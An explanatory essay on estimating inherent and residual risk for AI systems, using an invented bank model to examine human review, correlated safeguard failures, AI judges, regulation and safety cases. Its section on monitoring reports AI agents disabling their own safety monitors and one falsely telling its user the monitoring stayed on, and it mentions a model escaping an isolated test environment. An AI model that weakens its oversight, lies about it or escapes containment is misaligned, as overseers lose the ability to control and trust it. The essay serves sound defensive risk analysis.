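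Planted errors also solve the identification problem with the ten losses a year, which any inherent figure could explain given some value of e. Suppose the employee catches 80 real errors in a month. If the bank assumes a catch rate of 90%, it will infer that there were about 89 errors and that nine got through. If the employee catches 40% of the planted errors, the better estimate is 80 ÷ 0.4, or 200 errors, of which 120 got through. The bank can now estimate both the inherent and the residual risk from measurements instead of imagining them.

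The method works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they were so obvious that the employee caught 80% of them, the bank would estimate 100 errors in total and think only 20 had escaped. The bank could avoid this by copying errors that customers reported later, since those got past the employee once. It should also spread the planted errors over the whole shift, given how much the performance of Anthropic's testers declined within one session.

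The test should also include correct outputs, because reviewers can do harm by rejecting them. The dermatology physicians did most of their damage this way, and an employee who rejected every refund would catch all the improper ones but also turn down the valid ones. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), an experiment with 280 runs of AI-assisted social science, counted it as a success when the person in charge found a design flaw and refused to approve publication. That is reasonable for a control meant to stop bad work, but counting such refusals does not show how often reviewers reject good work.

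### What the rules credit

Rules have long relied on human review without requiring such measurements. In 2022 Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argued that people often cannot do the oversight that policies assign to them, and that such policies can make flawed systems seem more legitimate than they are. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that the oversight worked before relying on it.

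Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Providers must also enable the people in charge to remain aware of automation bias. But awareness is a weak protection, judging by the trained doctors in Pakistan, and the article sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

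Human review mostly does not affect whether a system is high-risk under the Act. A credit-scoring system, for example, stays on the Act's list of high-risk uses even if an employee approves each decision. The provider takes that review into account later, when judging the residual risk under Article 9.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. One qualifying condition covers systems that detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, provided they are not meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment "without proper human review". The classification of such a system already includes credit for the reviewer. If the reviewer nearly always defers to the system, the system has more influence than its class implies, and the duties that would have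 exposed this, including those in Article 14, no longer apply. Systems that profile people cannot use the exception, so it would probably not help a bank with credit scoring.

None of these provisions applies yet. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 6, 9 and 14. The rules will apply to the systems on the list from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

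Singapore's approach is closer to a bank's self-assessment. In its draft guidelines of November 2025, MAS asked financial institutions to rate each use of AI before and after controls, according to Baker McKenzie's summary, *Singapore*. Human review is a control, so it should count only in the residual rating. Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* adds that the ratings cover impact, complexity and reliance, and that human oversight should account for automation bias and decision fatigue.

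A bank that includes reliance on a model in its inherent risk rating could count human review twice. It might say that it relies less on the model because an employee checks the output, lower the inherent rating for that reason, and then count the employee again as a control. If the employee catches half of 200 errors, 100 remain, but this bank would start from 100 and report that 50 remain. Auditors made the same mistake with preventive controls.

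MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. The parts on oversight and risk-management systems apply from October 2027 and the life-cycle controls from October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The guidelines cover AI agents, but MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 about what further guidance they need, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. Before then, a bank that wants to count an employee's approval of an agent's actions as reducing risk could start by planting a few dangerous requests among the ordinary ones to see whether the employee catches them.

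## When safeguards fail together or the AI system weakens them

The customer-service model has both a filter and an employee who reviews replies, so its unit needs one miss rate for the two together. The obvious method is to multiply their separate rates. If the filter misses 5% of wrong replies and the employee misses 20%, the pair should miss 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, and ten of every 1,000 wrong replies would reach customers.

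That is correct only if the employee does as well on the 50 wrong replies that the filter passed as on wrong replies in general. Suppose the employee trusts the filter, skims whatever it has let through and misses 60% of the 50. Then 30 wrong replies reach customers, or 3%. The residual risk is three times what the unit reported, although both of its original figures were accurate. By themselves, the two miss rates only place the combined rate somewhere between 0% and 5%. The formula for the pair should be:

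residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − e of the filter) × (1 − e of the reviewer on what the filter passes)

Auditors have a similar problem when they multiply inherent risk by control risk.

Assuming that safeguards fail independently can cause a larger error the more safeguards there are. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but one in ten if they always fail in the same circumstances, in which case nine of them add nothing. Real safeguards presumably fall somewhere in between, so an overseer who sees a tiny residual risk figure should check whether it came from multiplying the individual failure rates, which assumes independence.

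Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it fails more often. The same reasoning applies to buying a second check for the bank's filter. A check that misses 10% of all errors, but 80% of those the filter passes, leaves 4% of all errors undetected. A check that misses 30% of all errors, and the same share of those the filter passes, leaves 1.5%.

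### Why safeguards miss the same errors

Some errors are harder than others for both software and people to spot. In the table, the filter and the employee work separately, and their mistakes are independent within each row.

| Wrong replies | Filter misses | Employee alone would miss | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 easy ones | 9 (1%) | 135 (15%) | about 1 |
| 100 hard ones | 41 (41%) | 65 (65%) | about 27 |
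| All 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 200 (20%) | about 28 |

The overall miss rates are still 5% and 20%, but about 28 wrong replies get through instead of ten. In this table, that happens because the filter has removed most of the easy errors and the employee does badly on the hard ones that remain, not because the employee trusts the filter too much.

Safeguards can also fail together because they share a source of information. If the supplier trained both the model and the filter on documents that contain last year's loan terms, the model may state the old terms and the filter may approve them. An employee who looks up the terms in the same outdated documents will approve them too. Using one model to check another of the same kind makes such shared errors more likely.

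Alerts create another link, because they determine what the reviewer looks at. Apart from refunds, the bank's employee reads only the replies that the filter marks as doubtful, whereas the figures above assume that the employee reads every reply the filter passes. Suppose the filter marks 20 of the 50 wrong replies it fails to block and passes the other 30 unmarked. An employee who catches 80% of the wrong replies they read stops 16, so 34 reach customers. Better training could reduce that number to 30 but no further. AI developers use similar arrangements. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry association, describes staff reviewing outputs that automatic classifiers have flagged.

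One fault can disable several safeguards at once, as when the setting that switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for contractors also switched off the logs. If the bank's employee read every reply, losing only the filter would let through 200 of the 1,000 errors, losing only the employee would let through 50, and losing both would let through all 1,000. But if the employee reads only marked replies, losing the filter alone lets through all 1,000, because the filter no longer marks any replies for the employee to read. The inherent rating is useful here because it shows how large the risk is when no safeguard works.

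### Correlated errors among AI models

Engineers knew about this problem long before they used AI models to check each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. The paper also describes a recent study by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve AI models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five of the programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

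*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

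In the same study, some models graded others. A grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. If a bank upgrades both its model and its filter, the model may therefore make fewer errors, but the filter may recognise a smaller share of them.

The most direct evidence on safeguards comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested checks that decide whether an AI agent's proposed action should go ahead. The test used 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Four of the checks were AI models acting as judges, and another was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the action's text. The table compares the number of dangerous actions that got past every check in a combination with the number expected if the checks failed independently.

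| Combination | Predicted misses | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 6 | 29 |
| Three AI judges from one developer | 1 | 26 |
| One AI judge and the fixed rules | 8 | 7 |

The third judge caught 83% of the dangerous actions alone, but only three of the 29 that the other two had missed. The fixed rules caught 87% alone, and 22 of the 26 that got past all three judges. A judge's solo score was therefore a poor guide to how much it added to the others. Yang found that extra rules for cloud computing reduced the number of dangerous actions the rules missed by a fifth, but stopped none that three judges together would have let through.

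A judge from another developer caught 21 of the same 26 actions, which seems to support mixing suppliers, although it referred eight of them to a person instead of blocking them. It referred 47 of all 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if every referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if none does. If a reviewer stopped 40% of the referred actions, the rate would be about 6.5%. A bank counts the same catch twice if it credits its filter for every referral and also credits the employee for acting on it. Yang found no clear advantage from mixing developers in the comparisons with the best records.

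These results do not make fixed rules a safe choice in general. The rules missed 52.9% of the actions in a set they were not designed for. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges but could not establish that they were independent. No attacker in the test adapted to the checks, though someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. It is also unclear why the judges missed the same actions. Estimates of the share of the overlap due to shared difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

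### Testing safeguards in combination

The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers test safeguards individually and together. Individual tests identify weak parts, while combined tests are closer to real use and can reveal faults that appear only when the parts interact. The Forum also reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to model residual risk by comparing the protected system with an unprotected baseline, then varying the assumptions to see which matter most. For the bank, raising the filter's miss rate from 5% to 6% would increase residual risk by a fifth, whereas raising the employee's miss rate on passed replies from 20% to 60% would triple it.

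The bank can measure that second rate without asking the employee to read 1,000 wrong replies. It could run 1,000 known errors through the filter and plant the 50 or so that pass in the employee's ordinary queue over several weeks. If the two safeguards are independent, the employee should miss about ten. If the employee misses 30, the bank has to report 3%. The bank should keep any "doubtful" marks the filter attached and send unmarked replies wherever they would normally go, since a reply that never reaches the employee counts as a miss.

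### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

The formula also assumes that the source of the risk does not affect the control. This is true of a faulty payment, which does not alter the check that should catch it, but an AI agent that writes or repairs software may be able to change the systems that monitor it.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened its internal safety monitoring during coding work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One of them falsely told its user that it had left the monitoring in place. OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety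 monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which agents started software with monitoring switched off.

A risk rating can depend heavily on whether agents switch off a monitor by accident or are more likely to do so when they are doing something harmful. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions while it is running, and agents leave it off in 2% of their tasks. If they do so by accident, about 2% of harmful actions should fall in those tasks, and the monitor would catch 93% of harmful actions overall (0.95 × 0.98). If agents are more likely to switch it off when they are doing something harmful, a fifth of the harmful actions might fall in those tasks. The monitor would then catch only 76%, and the number it misses would rise from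 69 in 1,000 to 240.

In the second case, the monitor's log would record 760 harmful actions instead of 931, which could mislead an overseer into thinking the agents were behaving better. Asking the agents would not settle the question, given the false denial. The overseer needs a separate record of when the monitor was running.

Two incidents, even with the others that OpenAI mentioned, are weak evidence of how often this happens. OpenAI discovered them, so the agents had not escaped all oversight, but it could disclose only the cases it knew about.

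### More capable models and weaker monitoring

If a more capable model makes its safeguards less effective, residual risk can rise much faster than inherent risk. Suppose a model would attempt 100 harmful actions a year and a monitor stops 95% of them, so 5 get through. Its successor would attempt 200, and the same monitor stops only 85% of them, so 30 get through. An overseer who updated the estimate of inherent risk but still assumed the monitor stops 95% would expect 10.

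OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which inherent risk seems to have risen and safeguards seem to have become less effective. The company had trained a model to keep working on long tasks, which gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured some of the ways it failed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited use. Developers can therefore recover some of the lost effectiveness if they notice the loss.

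A model can become more capable without becoming more dangerous. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in OpenAI's simulation of ordinary programming work. But a fall in flags is harder to interpret if the model has also become harder to monitor. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic has become more concerned about this as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

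Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. Such a monitor might catch a problem that the model never writes down, and it would then fail in different circumstances from an output filter. Anthropic already uses some of these monitors, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that probes, which are simple classifiers that read internal activity, generally need retraining for each new version of a model.

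OpenAI advises developers who use its monitoring service to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions, because monitoring can miss problems. Depending on how a developer connects to the model, the service can stop the model automatically, can only send alerts, or offers no coverage. A bank whose connection is not covered should not count the service as a safeguard when it estimates its residual risk.

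### Limits enforced outside the model

Some safeguards depend much less on how the model behaves. OpenAI lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as its layers of protection. Alignment concerns the model's own behaviour, so it cannot also be the protection against failures in that behaviour. Sandboxing constrains the model from outside by running it in an isolated environment with restricted access. The Frontier Model Forum argues that such restrictions limit the harm a model can do even if other safeguards fail.

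The customer-service model could pay out £1 million a day in wrong refunds if nobody reviewed them. Suppose the bank's payment system caps payments made on the model's instructions at £20,000 a day. The bank can then lose at most £20,000 a day, whether the model makes mistakes, a customer has manipulated it or its supplier has replaced it overnight. The bank can rely on that figure without estimating how often the model errs, and can test the cap by submitting refunds above the limit.

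This is a good reason to credit such limits more readily than filters or monitors, but only for the harms they cover. The cap does not reduce the risk of misstated loan terms. A limit also works only if the system cannot get around it, and the model that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped from an isolated test environment. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the incident showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

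A limit deserves less credit if the model can change it. The bank should therefore check which people and software have permission to raise the £20,000 cap. If the model's account has that permission, the cap is only as reliable as the model's behaviour.

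## What overseers could use instead of an inherent-risk rating

Critics of the inherent rating have proposed replacements, and engineers in other industries use methods that could also replace it. This section compares five of these alternatives using an invented year of the bank's customer-service model. Over 250 working days the model writes 50,000 replies, or 200 a day, and 1,000 of them are wrong. The filter blocks 950 of the wrong replies. The employee reads every reply the filter passes, catches 20 of the 50 remaining errors and misses 30. The unit rates 30 wrong replies a year as a "low" residual risk.

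### Risk when key controls fail

Jack Jones redefined inherent risk as, in the FAIR Institute's wording, "the amount of risk that exists when key controls fail". To apply this definition, the bank names the controls it relies on most, describes a failure of each, and estimates the losses while everything else runs as usual. The description should include how long the failure lasts and who knows about it. Suppose the employee trusts the filter, so they skim and miss 60% of the errors it passes. If they knew the filter was off, they would read carefully and miss only 20%.

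| What fails for one week | Wrong replies that reach customers that week |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 |
| The employee is away | 1 |
| The filter is off and the employee knows | 4 |
| The filter is off and nobody notices | 12 |
| Both | 20 |

The bank depends far more on the filter than on the employee, and an alarm for filter failure would prevent eight of the 12 errors. The bank could test this by running a week of recorded questions through a copy of the service with the filter off, then planting the wrong replies in the employee's queue.

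Someone still has to decide which controls are key, which the inherent rating was partly used for. With two safeguards, the bank can consider the failure of each one and then of both. With ten, there are 1,023 combinations, and the bank has to choose among them. Jones has since developed a model of how controls affect each other. The FAIR Institute's *5 Key Insights from FAIR-CAM on Analyzing Effectiveness of Cybersecurity Controls* describes it as a way to measure how much controls reduce risk, individually or as a system.

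The weekly figures also leave out how often the filter fails. If it fails unnoticed for one week every two years, the failures raise the average by about six wrong replies a year.

### Current risk and target risk

Alex Sidorenko and Paladin Risk would stop estimating what the risk would be without controls. Instead, they compare the risk a bank runs today with the risk it would run after specified improvements. Paladin Risk wants every control to have an owner, performance measures set in advance and a monitoring schedule. For the filter, the measure might be the share of known errors it blocks each month.

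On RISK-ACADEMY, Sidorenko describes managers who choose the improvements that reduce risk most for each dollar. Suppose the bank could pay £40,000 for a filter that misses half as many errors, which would cut wrong replies from 30 a year to 15. Or it could pay £10,000 to have the employee look up the answer before reading the model's reply. The employee would then miss 40% of the errors that the current filter passes, leaving 20 wrong replies a year. For every £1,000, the lookup removes one wrong reply and the better filter removes about 0.4. The bank would need both changes to meet a target of ten a year.

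Sidorenko would do this calculation with a range of possible losses instead of an average, because an average hides rare, very large losses. He recommends value at risk, the loss the bank expects to exceed in only, say, one year in 20.

This is a good way to decide what to improve, but an overseer cannot tell from the current and target figures alone which safeguards must not fail.

The evidence that Paladin Risk asks for would help with that. A bank that monitors its safeguards knows that the filter blocked 950 errors and the employee caught 20. Adding the 30 that customers reported or later checks found gives a total of 1,000. By counting actual errors instead of imagining them, a bank that follows the critics' advice can therefore arrive at the figure they told it not to estimate.

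*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for AI developers. The developer sets a limit on risk, then pairs each level of a risk indicator, such as a model's score on a hacking test, with a minimum level of safeguard performance. If the safeguards fall short, development stops until they improve.

With a limit of 30 wrong replies, the bank would need safeguards that stop 97% of them if its model makes 1,000, and 98.5% if the next model makes 2,000. The required strength depends on what the model does before the safeguards act, so calculating it still requires the inherent figure. Campos and colleagues also suggest that developers keep a register of both inherent and residual risk levels. They concede that current methods make it hard to link a test score to a quantity of real harm.

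### Assuming that disruption will happen

The Basel Committee tells banks to assume that disruptions will occur. Under its guidance on operational resilience, the ability to keep critical operations going, each bank decides how much disruption it would accept in a range of "severe but plausible scenarios".

In one such scenario, the customer-service model, the filter and the employee's documents all still contain last year's loan terms. One reply in ten is now wrong, and 20 customers a day receive false information. If the bank would tolerate 50 misinformed customers, it has two and a half days to notice. If the first complaint takes five days to reach the right person, 100 customers will have been misinformed by then.

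The bank could fix this with little work by having someone from the lending team compare ten replies a day with the new terms. That person would have about a 65% chance of finding a wrong reply on the first day and an 88% chance by the end of the second, when 40 customers would have received false information.

If the bank stopped the model, staff would have to answer 200 questions a day. At five minutes each, that is nearly 17 hours of work, so the bank needs about three trained people on call. Without them, managers may hesitate to use the off switch, and an overseer should treat the switch as a weaker safeguard.

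The approach doesn't require an estimate of how likely the scenario is, which makes it attractive for rare and severe events, where likelihood is mostly guesswork. But somebody has to think of the scenario, and a tolerance makes sense only for harm that can be repaired. The bank can compensate 50 borrowers, but a developer whose model helped someone build a weapon would have no comparable way to repair the harm.

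A model that misinforms customers but stays in service may not count as a disruption, since the Committee's definition concerns keeping operations running. The Committee treats resilience and operational risk management as connected but having different goals, and it still expects banks to set limits on inherent and residual risk.

### Ceilings on credit

Engineers in process industries such as chemicals and fuel storage use layer of protection analysis, which limits how much credit they can give a safeguard, whatever its owner believes. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001) reports that companies sometimes decided how many protective layers a plant needed based on emotional appeals or who argued loudest.

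The analyst starts with an initiating event, such as a stuck gauge on a fuel tank, and multiplies its frequency by the chance that each layer of protection fails. If the gauge sticks during filling once every ten years, and there is a one-in-ten chance that both the alarm and the operator fail, the tank overflows once a century.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, allows no separate credit in a simple analysis for a layer that shares a sensor, valve or operator with another layer or with the initiating event. The site must also keep testing each layer.

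For an ordinary alarm that an operator has to act on, the guidance does not let a site claim a failure probability below 0.1, so e, as used for the bank, cannot exceed 0.9. To claim a lower probability, the site has to put the whole alarm function, including the operator, through a formal assessment. Even then it cannot claim a safety level of SIL 2, which corresponds to a failure probability of 0.01 or less.

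Good test results do not raise this ceiling. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reports 98 drills at three companies. In the version it describes, a supervisor handed an operator a card with an alarm on it and timed the response. The operators passed all 98 drills, but the credit stayed at 0.1. That record suggests a failure rate below about 3%, but the drills did not test whether anyone would have noticed the alarm.

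The equipment can fail as well. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* calculates that the hardware in an ordinary control system contributes 0.045 to the failure probability even if the operator is perfect. The Process Improvement Institute (2011) noted that some companies give human response no credit, partly because human error rates are hard to estimate and measure.

The bank's filter stops 95% of errors, but if the bank adopted the ceiling of 0.9, it could credit the filter with stopping only 900 of the 1,000. It could give the employee no credit, because Bridges and colleagues require a correct response at least nine times in ten and this employee misses 60% of the errors that reach them. The bank would have to report 100 wrong replies a year, more than three times the actual number.

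The ceiling alone would not have protected the bank. An analyst who gave both safeguards the maximum of 0.9 without testing them would report ten wrong replies, a third of the true figure. Bridges and colleagues write that some organisations claim the full credit for people because they have a procedure and a training programme. The rules on testing and independence therefore matter more than the number 0.1.

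The fuel-storage guidance also covers people who check each other's work, which is closer to what the bank's employee does. A checker may assume that an experienced colleague got it right, and the colleague may take less care because someone else will check the work. The analyst has to explain what will alert the checker to an error that the colleague missed, and should claim no credit for the check if in doubt.

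These are good questions to ask about anyone who reviews an AI model's output. If the employee read only the replies that the filter marks as doubtful, both safeguards would depend on the filter, and the bank could count them as only one layer.

Analysts often misjudge whether protective layers are independent. A note on the website of UKOPA (2025), an association of British pipeline operators, reports that regulators reviewed a sample of assessments made after Buncefield and found "fundamental errors" in how sites had calculated and assigned independent layers. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) argues that independence is often infeasible in complex systems. In such cases it recommends fault trees, which work back from a harm to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

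The ceiling of 0.1 was also not designed for AI systems that look for ways around their safeguards. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) warns that AI systems can actively exploit vulnerabilities, and that past failures may not predict future risks as the systems' abilities grow. A bank that adopts the ceiling should treat it as a cautious convention rather than a measured limit.

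Some recent designs apply the principles without the rating. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes spreading safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations so that they are less likely to fail together. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) goes further by separating the AI from the safety function. The AI shows operators where leaking hydrogen may spread, while an independent shutdown system built on conventional logic performs the safety function, so nobody has to credit the AI with preventing an accident. The bank's £20,000 limit on daily refunds works the same way, provided the model cannot change it.

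### Safety cases

Google requires a written argument called a safety case for a model at a critical level. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes reusable safety case templates for AI systems.

The bank might claim that no more than 40 wrong replies a year reach customers. Suppose that in one test the filter missed 50 of 1,000 known errors, and in another the employee missed 30 of 50 errors that the filter had passed. Even if the bank is certain that the model makes 1,000 errors a year, results from tests of this size are consistent with about 21 to 43 wrong replies reaching customers. Because that range extends above 40, the bank must test more, improve a safeguard or make a weaker claim.

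The case should also list its defeaters, the facts that would undermine the claim if they were true. For the bank these could include:

- The employee trusts the filter too much. The second test already allows for this, because it used errors that the filter had passed.
- The model, the filter and the employee all rely on the same outdated loan terms. The bank has no answer yet.
- Some replies reach customers without passing through the filter. The bank has not compared the two sets of logs.
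- The supplier replaces the model after the tests. The bank has an answer if its contract requires notice and it retests before the change.

Instead of an inherent-risk rating, overseers could use a list of the open defeaters in a safety case, meaning the unresolved reasons its argument might be wrong, to decide what to ask next. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a full table of defeaters for a worked AI safety case, some of them still open. An open defeater does not mean the case will fail, but it shows where the case needs more evidence or argument. The team also withdrew one step of its argument, about the equivalence of two kinds of oversight, because it lacked evidence.

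People who set out to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons to think it is not. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that only confirms what its writers had already decided. Feakins and colleagues think that current AI safety cases risk this because the cases tend to rely on tests at the time of release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because test planes fail to crash. The bank could reduce the risk by starting its safety case before it chooses a supplier and by paying someone outside the unit to add defeaters.

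### Smaller counterfactuals

The table compares the five results with the single figure of 30 wrong replies a year. Its last column lists what people still have to imagine when using each method.

| Method | Result for the bank's model | What the overseer learns beyond "30 a year" | What people still have to imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key controls fail | 12 wrong replies in a week if the filter stops unnoticed | Which safeguard the bank depends on most | One named failure |
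| Current and target risk | 30 now, ten after two improvements | What would lower the risk, and at what cost | Controls the bank does not yet have |
| Operational resilience | 100 misinformed customers, against a tolerance of 50 | Whether the bank would notice a fault in time | A severe but plausible event |
| Ceilings on credit | 100 a year | How much of the low figure depends on credit the safeguards have not earned | What each error would do if no layer stopped it |
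| Safety case | A claim of "at most 40" that the tests do not yet support | Which unanswered facts could overturn the rating | Circumstances that would defeat the claim |

Every row has an entry in the last column. Layer of protection analysis comes closest to an ordinary inherent rating. The fuel-storage guidance tells analysts to leave all protective measures out of the diagram of the harm's causes, partly so that they notice causes that have no protection. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's book has index entries for "unmitigated consequence frequency", another name for an inherent figure.

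A critic who rejected all counterfactuals could not go beyond the count of 30. Even saying that the filter "works" implies that some replies would have reached customers without it. Critics of the inherent rating accept such counterfactuals whenever they ask for evidence that a control is effective, so their objection must be to counterfactuals that nobody can check.

The smaller versions are much less open to that complaint, because the bank can switch off a copy of its filter today but cannot find out what its losses would be without laws, honest staff or a building.

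The right baseline for inherent risk depends on the decision, as an example from Risktec shows. To decide how well guardrails and a harness protect people on scaffolding, an assessor would assess the inherent risk as if neither were there. If guardrails are standard and the only question is what to add, the assessor can assume they are in place, especially since the accident data probably comes from sites that have them. Risktec adds that it would be perverse to assess a fuel store by assuming that the tank is missing.

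Jones's redefinition and layer of protection analysis both keep a level of risk before controls and state which controls are absent, so they improve the definition of inherent risk rather than replace it. Current and target risk is a real alternative when overseers are deciding what to improve next. Resilience planning and safety cases serve different purposes, and either can use an inherent-risk figure. In the worked AI case, for example, many defeaters would be fatal to an argument that rested only on the model's inability to cause harm. They matter less there because the case also relies heavily on controls, and a reader can see how much depends on inability and how much on controls.

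Unlike the traditional rating, the smaller counterfactuals can miss the effect of safeguards failing together. A bank that considers the failure of only one safeguard at a time will find at most 12 wrong replies a week, but 20 would get through if both failed. That 20 is the last line of the weekly table, and multiplying it by the 50 working weeks in the year gives the inherent risk of 1,000 wrong replies.
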